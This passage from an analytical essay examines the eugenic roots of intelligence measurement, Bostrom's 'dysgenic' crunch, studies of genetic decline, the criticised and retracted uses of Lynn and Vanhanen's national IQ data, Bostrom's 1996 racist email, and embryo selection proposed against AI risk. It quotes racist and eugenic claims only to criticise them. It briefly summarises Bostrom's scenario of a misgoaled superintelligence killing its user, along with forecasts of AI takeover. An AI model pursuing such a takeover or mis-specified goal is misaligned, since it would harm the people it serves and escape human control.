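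Some philosophers want to give up the single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they argue that no one can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices, because for any formula, another equally plausible one will rank systems differently. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. GPT-5's profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, fits this description.

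In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a system's expected performance across a range of tasks. In their example, engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo can try to make a robot good at all three without believing in a hidden "athletic intelligence". Measuring generality therefore doesn't require assuming that a hidden trait causes performance. But expected performance depends on how often each task comes up, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

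### Which parts of the score depend on the history

If Cattell had published the same research on abilities but opposed eugenics all his life, the scores in the table would be the same, and GPT-5 would still be unable to recall a film the following weekend.

Removing the influence of eugenics from mental testing altogether might have made more difference. Factor analysis can find only abilities that somebody has tested, and early testers, many of them eugenicists, wanted quick ways to rank large numbers of children, recruits and immigrants. Psychologists with other aims might have put more effort into measuring practical judgement, cooperation or manual skill, and CHC theory might then have more broad abilities. If an eleventh domain were added and the other ten results stayed the same, GPT-5's total would be 52 per cent if it scored zero in the new domain and 61 per cent if it earned full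 marks. This is speculative, since schools and armies needed cheap tests whatever they thought about heredity.

The equal weights come from the authors' uncertainty about machines, so they would probably withstand criticism. Reynolds's weights are more open to criticism because they depend on human loadings, and therefore on which tests psychologists happened to give to which people.

The single total may be the part of the AGI Score that owes most to early intelligence research. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues, following Stephen Jay Gould, that early disputes over g were partly about whether people belong in a single social hierarchy. Readers used to IQ expect intelligence to come as one number, and the AGI Score provides one, even though the paper that defines it advises against reporting it alone. But a single scale need not come from eugenics.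 Legg and Hutter derived one from the mathematics of prediction, and anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived needs some kind of threshold.

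## Hereditary decline and national IQ figures in writing on existential risk

CHC theory classifies abilities and does not predict how common they will be in later generations. Many eugenicists, however, feared that civilised populations would become less intelligent because their ablest members had the fewest children. A founding paper on existential risk contains a cautious version of this fear.

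### Bostrom's "dysgenic" scenario

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed about two dozen such risks. He called sudden extinctions "bangs", and his examples include nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into the far more capable "posthuman" civilisation that he hoped for. The third of his five possible causes of a crunch is "dysgenic" pressures. "Dysgenic", which he put in quotation marks, is a term from eugenics for genetic decline.

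In a passage of four short paragraphs, Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people. He writes that there "seems" to be a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility. If such selection continued for a very long time, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, or "lover of many offspring".

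The rest of the passage gives three reasons for not worrying much. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he notes that nobody had settled whether people had gained any important intellectual ability. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. He also thought human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue moot first. He considered crunches of every kind much less likely than bangs, but thought they would deserve a closer look if technological and economic progress slowed substantially. Such a slowdown would also weaken two of his three reasons, which assume rapid progress.

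Bostrom cites no source for the claim about fertility. For the rise in IQ scores, he cites a 1987 article by James Flynn and a 1999 article on short-sightedness, intelligence and the growth of the human neocortex. For the slowness of evolution, he cites a book on medical nanotechnology and an FAQ on transhumanism for which he was lead author. None of his 104 references is to Richard Lynn, the psychologist who did most to revive the idea of genetic decline. Readers therefore cannot check where the fertility claim came from or trace it to a particular eugenicist.

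### The older argument

Ronald Fisher and Raymond Cattell both warned of genetic decline in the 1930s, and Herrnstein and Murray repeated the warning in *The Bell Curve*. In a passage that *The Bell Curve Revisited* quotes, they describe a "professional consensus" that the United States had experienced "dysgenic pressures" for most or all of the twentieth century. Bostrom's heading also uses the phrase "dysgenic pressures", but so did other writers on the subject, so this does not show that he took it from *The Bell Curve*.

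Lynn, who signed the 1994 statement, argued in his book *Dysgenics* (1996) that modern populations were deteriorating genetically in health, intelligence and character, because medicine and welfare had weakened natural selection while the less able had larger families. He openly advocated eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* describes him receiving an honour for his contributions to "Eugenics and Psychometrics". By his own account, he then gave a speech that blamed the decay of European civilisation on "the immigration of non-European peoples".

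Lynn thought hereditary decline was serious and already under way. Bostrom described it as a possibility that would probably never matter, did not mention race, and proposed no policy on who should have children. But he repeated a eugenic claim and treated a correlation between achievement and family size as if it were selection on genes. Whether the correlation reflects such selection depends on how heritable the achievement is and whether the genes themselves affect family size.

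### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have a simple formula for how much one generation of selection changes a trait:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, and the whole population's average. Heritability here includes only genetic effects that add up and so pass reliably from parent to child.

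Suppose that a quarter of adults have an IQ of 85, half have 100 and a quarter have 115, and that these groups have 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 children on average. The population's average is 100. Counting each adult once per child gives 99.25, so the selection differential is −0.75. If heritability is 0.5, the next generation's average falls by 0.375 points:

0.5 × (−0.75) = −0.375

If a generation is thirty years, that is a fall of 0.125 points per decade, and a fall of 15 points would take 1,200 years. If the three groups had 3, 2 and 1 children instead, the selection differential would be −3.75 and the fall would be about 0.63 points per decade.

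The formula assumes that the environment stays the same and that the same genes affect both test scores and family size. If long schooling delays parenthood regardless of a person's genes, part of the selection differential does not reflect selection on genes, and the formula overstates the decline. The formula can also understate the decline, as it did in Iceland.

### The Icelandic study

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used DNA to measure selection. Most of them worked at deCODE genetics, a company in Reykjavik with genetic data on a large part of Iceland's population and a nearly complete family tree of everyone born there since 1910. They calculated a polygenic score for education from about 620,000 genetic markers, which they weighted using data on 278,948 people from outside Iceland. The score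 explained only 3.74 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' education.

The researchers then compared the scores of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 with the number of children each had. For each standard deviation increase in score, women had an average of 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. High scorers mostly started having children later, and women had their first child about seven months later for each standard deviation. The link between score and family size disappears if children born to women of 21 or younger and to men of 22 or younger are left out. The selection therefore depended on who became a parent very young, which contraception and longer schooling can change within a generation.

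Dividing 0.084 by the women's average of 2.84 children gives a selection differential of about −0.030 standard deviations. The calculation doesn't require a heritability estimate, because the score comes directly from DNA. A mother passes on only half of her genes, so mothers lowered the average score by 0.015 standard deviations per generation. After adding the fathers' share and accounting for high scorers having children later, Kong and colleagues calculated a fall of 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

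They also compared the scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. This first suggested a decline of 0.018 per decade, but high scorers tend to live longer and the team collected its samples between 1998 and 2014, so the oldest people in the data had higher scores than their generation as a whole. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the decline was 0.012. Kong and colleagues settled on about 0.010 as a reasonable estimate.

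Education itself was a poor indicator of this selection. Men with higher scores had fewer children, but among men with similar scores, those with more education had slightly more. Anyone who applied the breeder's equation to men's schooling and family size would have missed the decline.

The team converted the decline to IQ points using data from 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test. One standard deviation of the genetic score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline was 0.038 points per decade. The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education, so the team also estimated the decline for the full genetic influence. If that influence accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in education, and the unmeasured part behaved like the measured part, the decline would be 0.30 points per decade.

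| Source of the change | IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Invented example, families of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 children | −0.125 |
| Invented example, families of 3, 2 and 1 children | −0.63 |
| Iceland, measured score only | −0.038 |
| Iceland, extrapolated to all genetic influences | −0.30 |
| Flynn effect, 1932 to 1978 | +3.0 |

The extrapolated figure is much less certain than the measured one. Kong and colleagues tested part of their reasoning with a weaker score that explained 2.52 per cent of the variation in education, and the declines in the two scores differed by almost exactly the predicted ratio. But that test covers only the range from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent, while the extrapolation extends to 30. Scores for education also partly reflect upbringing, so the 3.8 IQ points are not a purely genetic effect.

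### Does the Flynn effect answer the worry?

Test scores rose ten times as fast as even the extrapolated genetic decline would have lowered them. Riot IQ's *Average IQ by Country* cites a later analysis of 271 samples from 31 countries that found a similar rise, about 2.8 points per decade. Kong and colleagues could not measure the Flynn effect in their data, because the Icelanders had all taken their IQ tests within a few years.

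The rise in IQ scores does not refute the claim of genetic decline, because better conditions can raise scores while genetic changes push them down. The rise also may not continue, since scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries. Some of it may come from familiarity with the kind of puzzle used in tests, which would not make up for a loss of real ability, so Bostrom was right to leave open whether the rise reflects real gains.

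His point about slowness is a better answer, but it needs qualifying because he was concerned about the supply of very talented people, and a small fall in an average has a larger effect at the top of the range. If the average fell by 3 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 130 would drop from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent. This would take a century at the extrapolated Icelandic rate and almost eight centuries at the measured rate. Kong and colleagues think the effect could be profound if the trend lasted for many centuries, but they expect its size, and even its direction, to change with social conditions.

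Results from other populations support that expectation. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* examines 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people. Several of the scores changed steadily, by around 5 per cent of a standard deviation over thirty years, although emigration or the way volunteers joined the study might explain some of the change. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reviews studies from Norway, Finland and elsewhere in which education and family size are related in opposite ways in men and women. Bostrom's qualification "in some places" was therefore sensible.

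*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports the opposite trend over thousands of years, an increase in the genetic predictor of years of schooling. This does not prove that people were becoming cleverer. For most of that time nobody went to school, and the variants involved overlap heavily with ones that protect against type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for other reasons.

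Kong and colleagues cite Fisher's 1930 book for the idea that the genetic tendency towards education must be declining. Their data support him on the direction of the trend in twentieth-century Iceland, but are not evidence for his theory that this is why civilisations decay, or for controlling who has children.

### Lynn and Vanhanen's national IQs

Lynn also compiled the most widely used national IQ figures. In 2002 he and Tatu Vanhanen, a Finnish political scientist, published an average IQ for each of 185 countries. They collected test results from existing studies, converted them to a scale with the British average at 100, and adjusted them for the age of the test. They had no test results for more than half of the countries, so they estimated those averages from neighbouring countries. Lynn and colleagues later published several updates.

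The figures for sub-Saharan Africa have drawn the most detailed criticism. Lynn and Vanhanen put the region's average below 70. In *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues estimated it at about 82, which agreed with estimates based on international school tests. They did not treat the number as a measure of inborn ability. They called for more research on whether Western tests are biased against Africans, and pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores over time. If a country's scores rise by 3 points per decade, it gains 18 points, the difference between 82 and the test norm of 100, in about sixty years.

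Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the samples in the review came from educated elites, so their scores were too high. This kind of objection is fair, since African children who were in school when tested may not have been typical. But a compiler who discards unrepresentative samples must apply the same rule to low and high scores. In *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas found that Lynn and Meisenberg had applied their rules inconsistently. To check, Wicherts and his colleagues had independent raters judge each sample by fixed questions, such as whether the original researchers had considered it representative and whether they had drawn it at random.

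A London School of Economics blog post (LSE 2023) makes the same complaint about the whole dataset. Lynn never published a method for choosing samples, and the African samples he included had lower scores than those he left out. According to the post, even better sampling could not make a single figure for each country comparable worldwide, because every test involves cultural assumptions and disadvantages people with little schooling.

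Rebecca Sear, a professor of psychology at Brunel University of London, considers the data worthless. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*, she objects that the samples for some countries contain too many children or too many people from rural areas. The psychologist David Becker has since revised the figures, but Wicherts told Retraction Watch that the new version still had many of the old flaws and that he would not recommend it for research.

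Defenders point out that the figures correlate strongly with schooling, income and health. This shows that the figures are not random, but the same correlations would also appear if the tests mainly measured schooling, or if the compiler chose samples to fit his expectations. Warne (2022), who defends parts of the dataset, warns against assuming that a country's figure measures its average intelligence. He adds that no IQ score, for a person or a nation, measures inborn potential.

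### Retractions

In January 2020 Cory Clark and four colleagues reported in *Psychological Science* that declining religiosity went with rising homicide rates only in countries with relatively low average IQs. They used three versions of the national IQ figures, all based at least partly on Lynn's data. In their first analysis, the version that filled gaps with the averages of neighbouring countries covered 173 countries, while the version without such estimates covered 136.

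According to Psychological Science's *Retraction of Clark et al. (2020) and Editorial by Editor-in-Chief Patricia Bauer*, readers objected to the paper's content and data, and Clark and her colleagues asked the journal that June to withdraw it. Bauer's notice, *Retraction of "Declines in Religiosity Predict Increases in Violent Crime"*, gives their reasons. The IQ samples were unrepresentative and vulnerable to bias, and many of the homicide rates were estimates for countries that had reported no homicide data. When the authors removed those estimates, their effect disappeared, so the paper would have failed even with perfect IQ figures. They also worried that leaving it in print would prolong the use of Lynn and Vanhanen's numbers. Bauer remarked that critiques of those numbers had been available before publication. She and her predecessor apologised, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors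 in chief past and present apologize for publishing article* (2020).

Flawed national figures can also undermine research that favours environmental explanations. In 2010 Christopher Eppig and his colleagues concluded that infectious disease was the best predictor of a country's average IQ, which would be an argument for better public health. *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted their paper in 2024 because it relied on Lynn and Vanhanen's data, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024). Disease may well lower test scores, but researchers cannot use these figures to estimate by how much.

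Sear had reported the Eppig paper, and in November 2025 *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted another she had flagged. By then she had listed 174 studies using the data and written to 18 journals, but these were her only two successes. In December 2024, *IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction* (Devlin and Pegg, 2024) reported that the publisher Elsevier was reviewing its decision to publish Lynn's work, which includes more than 100 papers. About a year later, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that an expert assessment of the database was "nearing completion".

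Clear examples of papers on existential risk or AI risk that cite these national figures are hard to find. Bostrom's 2002 paper does not cite them. He wrote its first version in 2001, before Lynn and Vanhanen's book came out, and his passage concerns differences in family size within a society, so national averages would not have helped him. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation in Truthdig, the philosopher Émile Torres complains about the use of a different source, saying that several leading longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have cited Charles Murray approvingly.

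The figures could still enter such writing indirectly. One economist, who spoke to Retraction Watch anonymously, had used them in research on growth without fully understanding the controversy. An author predicting how much economic growth would increase with smarter people or machines might borrow a result from such a study without ever seeing Lynn's name.

### Bostrom's email and apology

In the mid-1990s, Bostrom was a student in London and posted to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed science fiction and future technologies. In a 1996 email, during a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added, "I like that sentence and think it is true". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quotes both remarks and reports that he also used a racial slur.

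Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls the email disgusting, says he apologised for it at the time, within 24 hours, and apologises again "unreservedly". He writes that it does not represent his views, "then or now". He does not explain how this fits with his 1996 statement that he thought the sentence was true.

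He goes on to describe his present views. He calls it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. On whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, he says that it is not his area of expertise and that he would leave the debate to people who know more. He says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours wide parental choice in genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. (He had already studied embryo selection with Carl Shulman.)

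Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, objected mainly to the apology. *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* says it read like damage control and that the answer about genes sounded like a "dog-whistle", a coded signal to racists. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* argues that people should judge an apology by how well it apologises, and calls Bostrom's one of the worst its author had ever seen. It doesn't claim that Bostrom got the science wrong.

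Declining to answer a question outside one's expertise is usually reasonable, and Neisser's task force had also found no scientific explanation for the gap between black and white Americans. But Bostrom had asserted an answer in his email and raised the question again in the document retracting it, so readers could reasonably expect him to say whether he now thought that answer lacked evidence. His silence on this does not prove that he believed the answer.

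The University of Oxford, where Bostrom worked, investigated. On 10 August 2023 it told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom added excerpts from the decision to the page with his apology. The decision is better evidence than a stranger's guess because the investigators dealt with him directly, but the excerpts do not include the evidence they considered.

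Vice mentions the email and the "dysgenic" passage together. The email is a good reason to read the passage closely, particularly the claim about fertility, which Bostrom made without a citation. The Icelandic data later supported that claim, for one country, and his view that any such change would be slow, and neither result depends on his character at 23.

His argument about AI in the same paper does not depend on heredity or group differences. He imagines that programmers give a superintelligent machine the wrong goal. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills that person. Refuting this would require showing that programmers can specify goals reliably, or that no machine could become so powerful.

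Bostrom's overall estimate depends more on his judgement. He thought it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion. Readers who distrust him can reasonably give that number less weight. Deleting the "dysgenic" scenario would hardly change the estimate, because the scenario is one of his "crunches", which he considered much less probable, all together, than the "bangs".

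## Embryo selection as a response to AI risk

In 2002 Bostrom mentioned genetic engineering mainly as a reason not to worry about hereditary decline. Several later writers on AI risk doubt that today's researchers are intelligent enough to make advanced AI safe, and they want parents to be able to select or edit embryos so that some of the next generation will be intelligent enough to do so. This proposal is the part of writing on AI risk that comes closest to the aims of the early eugenicists, because it concerns which children people have.

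### Why some writers want more intelligent people

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in a 2023 podcast interview that nobody would solve alignment within a few years, and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shares this hope. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing human embryos' genes. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), published as tsvibt, he writes that Yudkowsky considers human intelligence amplification (HIA) a main way to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), perhaps the main one, provided that the world first delays AGI for a while.

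The Berkeley Genomics Project's appeal for donations on Manifund, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, argues that aligning AGI is probably far too difficult for the current generation. It concludes that the only hope is to delay AGI until people can align it, and that more intelligent people would have a better chance. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* adds that the same technology would lower the risk of many diseases, which would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 post by a software developer who writes as GeneSmith, calls enhanced children a "backup plan". It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many writers on AI risk publish.

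Benson-Tilsen also offers a three-line argument based on Bostrom's "reversal test", in which people who oppose increasing something must consider whether they would rather decrease it. He writes that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one possible, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is open to question, because a world with fewer people able to build AGI might build it later, and he wants a delay himself. The effect on risk depends on whether extra intelligence helps the people who make AI safe more than the people who make it powerful.

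MIRI was unsure whether embryo selection would reduce the risk from AI. Its *New Paper* (2013), a blog post announcing an article on embryo selection by Shulman and Bostrom, suggests that a more intelligent humanity might be wiser and more likely to get AI right. But it also suggests that a supply of very clever people might speed up the work of building AGI more than the work of making it safe, because building AGI is easier to divide among large numbers of people.

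Enhanced people might also have goals that conflict with everyone else's. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Beren (2025) considers plans to create people with IQs in the 300s or higher and judges that aligning them would be harder than aligning AI. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* fears that such people would treat the rest of humanity as humans have treated animals. Another replies that the first enhanced people would be a small minority who could still have children with anyone. That is reassuring if the gains are modest, but modest gains are the least likely to produce people who can solve a problem that today's best researchers have not solved.

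A different hope is that enhanced people could keep pace with machines and remain in charge. Bostrom cast doubt on this in *Superintelligence* (2014) by pointing out that transistors already operate about ten million times as fast as neurons. He thought genetic technology could probably produce weak forms of superintelligence, but that machines had vastly greater potential.

### The selection calculation

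Shulman and Bostrom estimated what selection could achieve in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. They can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA before they choose one to implant. If they always chose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, the average gain over choosing at random would be:

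expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × accuracy of the predictor × genetic spread among siblings

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true genetic values among siblings, so a perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1. The spread is the standard deviation of siblings' genetic values, in IQ points.

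Siblings differ less than strangers do. As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the genetic variance among them is half that in the population. If heritability is 0.5, the genetic variance of IQ is 112.5 (half of 225) in the population and 56.25 among siblings. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5 points, which is the spread that Shulman and Bostrom used. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls this conservative and describes their simulation of 10 million couples. With perfect accuracy, choosing one embryo in ten gives:

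1.54 × 1 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points

Choosing one embryo in a hundred gives a gain of about 19 points. That is only about seven more than choosing one in ten, because each additional embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

### Realistic accuracy

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that embryo selection would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. They also examined large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

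Predictors have improved since. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests a new polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Comparing siblings removes most of the effect of upbringing, because they grow up with the same parents. In the population, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with test results 0.41 standard deviations higher, so the score explained about 16 per cent of the variance. Among siblings the figure was 0.36, so most of the association remained. UK Biobank's test is short and unreliable, and correcting for this raises the sibling figure to 0.46.

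The corrected figure gives an accuracy of roughly 0.65 for the formula. One standard deviation of the score corresponds to 0.46 × 15, or about 6.8 IQ points. Siblings' scores vary only 0.71 times as much as the population's, which reduces this to about 4.8 points, and dividing by 7.5 gives the accuracy.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with perfect accuracy | Gain with accuracy of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
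| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.8 |

GeneSmith's own estimates are a little lower, at about 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for a hundred.

These gains are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, a child selected from ten embryos would still score lower than an unselected sibling about three times in ten.

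The table also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern points out that it often does not, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second-best may not implant. With the best score of 2016, he calculated a gain of about 3 points from choosing one embryo out of ten. The gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points when he modelled the losses in two groups of real IVF patients. The new score is about two and a half times as good, so the same patients might now gain between 1 and 1.7 points. Younger couples who produce many healthy embryos would do better.

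### What companies sell

Genomic Prediction and Orchid, which dominated embryo screening in its early years, concentrated on disease. Newer companies also sell predictions of intelligence. According to GeneSmith, who used to work at Genomic Prediction, a start-up called Heliospect was the first to offer selection specifically for enhancement, and its customers could expect a gain of about 3 to 7 IQ points. By the calculation above, a gain of that size would take three to nine embryos, assuming all of them survived.

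Herasight sells an IQ predictor called CogPGT and has screened "hundreds of embryos", according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026). The same page reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and other professional bodies consider polygenic screening not ready for clinical use. This judgement is compatible with the new sibling results, since a score can predict a small average difference in a study and still be a poor basis for choosing between three embryos. Herasight also offers a longevity index and says that most people gain one to four years of healthy life. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes trying the index on a set of twenty embryos, where the healthiest gained 1.66 years.

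Ordinary embryo selection would do little for AI safety. If 10,000 average couples a year each had a child who gained the full 7.5 IQ points from selection, about 62 of those children would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 13 without it. The world already has millions of people in that range, and few of them work on alignment. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over the next fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. The advocates who worry about AI therefore mostly have stronger methods in mind.

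### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom thought that a second technology, iterated embryo selection, could make the gains far larger. Scientists would choose the best of a set of embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, and combine those to make new embryos. Each round would take months instead of a human generation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that choosing one embryo in ten would add up to 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten, allowing for diminishing returns. Only embryos from the last round would become children, and they would be less closely related to the people who raised them than ordinary children are.

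Nobody has done this with human cells. Gwern thought it was more than ten years away and would require many laboratory breakthroughs. The large estimates also depend on the assumption that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the measured range.

GeneSmith prefers editing embryos to selecting among them. He calculates that 500 changes to an embryo's DNA could raise its expected IQ by about 50 points, whereas choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise it by about 12. As evidence that selection can change a trait greatly, he points out that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. He grants that modern chickens are not especially healthy, but says breeders cared about health only where it affected production.

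Such forecasts warrant caution. GeneSmith himself says that by early 2025 no one had made more than about ten edits in stem cells. After publishing the post, he cut its predicted gain in life expectancy to a third of the original figure because he and his co-founder had misread how a study reported its results. He runs a gene-editing start-up and used the post to look for investors, so he has a financial interest in optimism, which he discloses.

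### Would the children grow up in time?

A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an embryo selected today will not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If AGI arrives within 15 years, the children will still be at school. Bostrom allowed even more time, with five to ten years for collecting genetic data, ten for parents to take up the technology and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up, so he expected little effect before the middle of the century.

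Advocates largely accept that enhanced children may grow up too late to help. GeneSmith gives a greater than 50 per cent chance that AI will have taken over the world before the first enhanced generation grows up. He thinks gene editing will matter in perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of possible futures, where AGI proves difficult or a disaster or war delays it, and that this chance justifies spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Benson-Tilsen expects more time. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent.

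A *FAQ* by an advocate on the same forum treats the objection as very common. According to the commenter, *New cause area* replies that bringing enhancement forward by ten years still helps if the horizon is 40 or 50 years. How much it helps depends on the annual risk. Suppose that enhanced adults would prevent an AI catastrophe, and that funding brings them forward from 45 years away to 35. If the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, there is a 9 per cent chance that the funding prevents one. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, that chance is only 1.6 per cent, because the catastrophe has usually happened before the 35 years are up. The people most alarmed about AI therefore have the least reason to expect embryo selection to help, unless they can also secure a long delay.

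The plan therefore requires a decades-long pause in AI development and cannot replace one. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of only six months.

### The sources behind the proposals

The proposals rely more on genetics than on older intelligence research. The estimates in *Superintelligence* use the share of variation in IQ associated with common genetic variants. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, lists studies of this kind, including one that attributes about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence to such variants. The discussion below the notes mentions Richard Lynn, but in connection with an environmental theory, that better nutrition explains the rise in IQ scores.

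| Source | What the proposals use it for | Link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's division of variance (1918) | Working out how much siblings differ | Author's advocacy; eugenic funding in part |
| The IQ scale | Stating gains in points | Terman's advocacy; eugenic purpose in some American uses |
| Cattell's idea of fluid intelligence | Test data, and the *FAQ*'s description of AGI | Author's advocacy |
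| Haley and Visscher's breeding scheme (1998) | Repeated selection | None known |
| UK Biobank's DNA and test scores | Estimating the effects of variants | None known |

MIRI says it first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* found the same procedure in a diagram in a 1998 paper on livestock breeding by the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher. Sparrow (2013), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, replaces the technique's neutral name with a damning one, "in vitro eugenics", and describes it as "the deliberate breeding of human beings in vitro".

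Even if the newer sources have no links to eugenics, their field may have eugenic origins. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis magazine, argues that behaviour genetics has such origins and provides the intellectual foundation for genetic studies of education and income. She adds that people who write about these studies for the public seem not to know this. Her argument is about what writers should know and does not address whether the studies are right.

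Some admirers of the new technology repeat eugenic claims. In *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, Kirkegaard welcomes Herasight's predictor with the words "Maybe we aren't doomed by dysgenics after all!" This is evidence of why he values the test, but not of why the company built it or why a couple would buy it.

### Is it eugenics?

A plan to produce a generation of geniuses fits the definition of eugenics. A couple who choose one of five embryos because they want a healthy child fit it less well, since they have no plan for the population. Most defenders of embryo selection have such couples in mind. They say the old programmes were evil because they used force and held their victims in contempt, and that a free choice for a child's benefit involves neither. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and considers the choice a duty. Symons, in *We have a moral obligation to increase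 the intelligence of our children*, quotes his view that "we ought to test embryos for such gene variants".

The argument from AI risk fits this defence badly because the main intended beneficiary is humanity rather than the child. Selecting for intelligence would often benefit both, since high intelligence is usually good for the person who has it. But if a variant raised both IQ and the risk of severe anxiety, a parent might reject it while someone who wanted more alignment researchers might accept it. Advocates can answer that parents would decide and that nobody would force the children into AI research. But parental choice protects the child only if parents know about such trade-offs and feel free to refuse.

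The liberal defence of embryo selection depends on parents choosing freely, but Bostrom himself gives reasons to doubt that they would feel free. In *Superintelligence*, he expects selection to spread among elites until it becomes what responsible parents do. Reluctant couples would then join in so that their children are not at a disadvantage. Nations would fear becoming "cognitive backwaters", and some might pay parents to select and might even favour traits such as docility and obedience. These pressures would leave parents much less free to choose, even without the sterilisation laws of the 1920s.

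Even modest gains could increase inequality. If 10 per cent of parents, with average IQs themselves, used embryo selection and their children gained the full 7.5 points, those children would make up about a quarter of everyone with an IQ above 130. Parents who could afford IVF and screening would probably be richer than average, so selection would add a genetic advantage to the ones their children already had. Public funding could spread the benefit more evenly, but it would also bring the state back into decisions about heredity.

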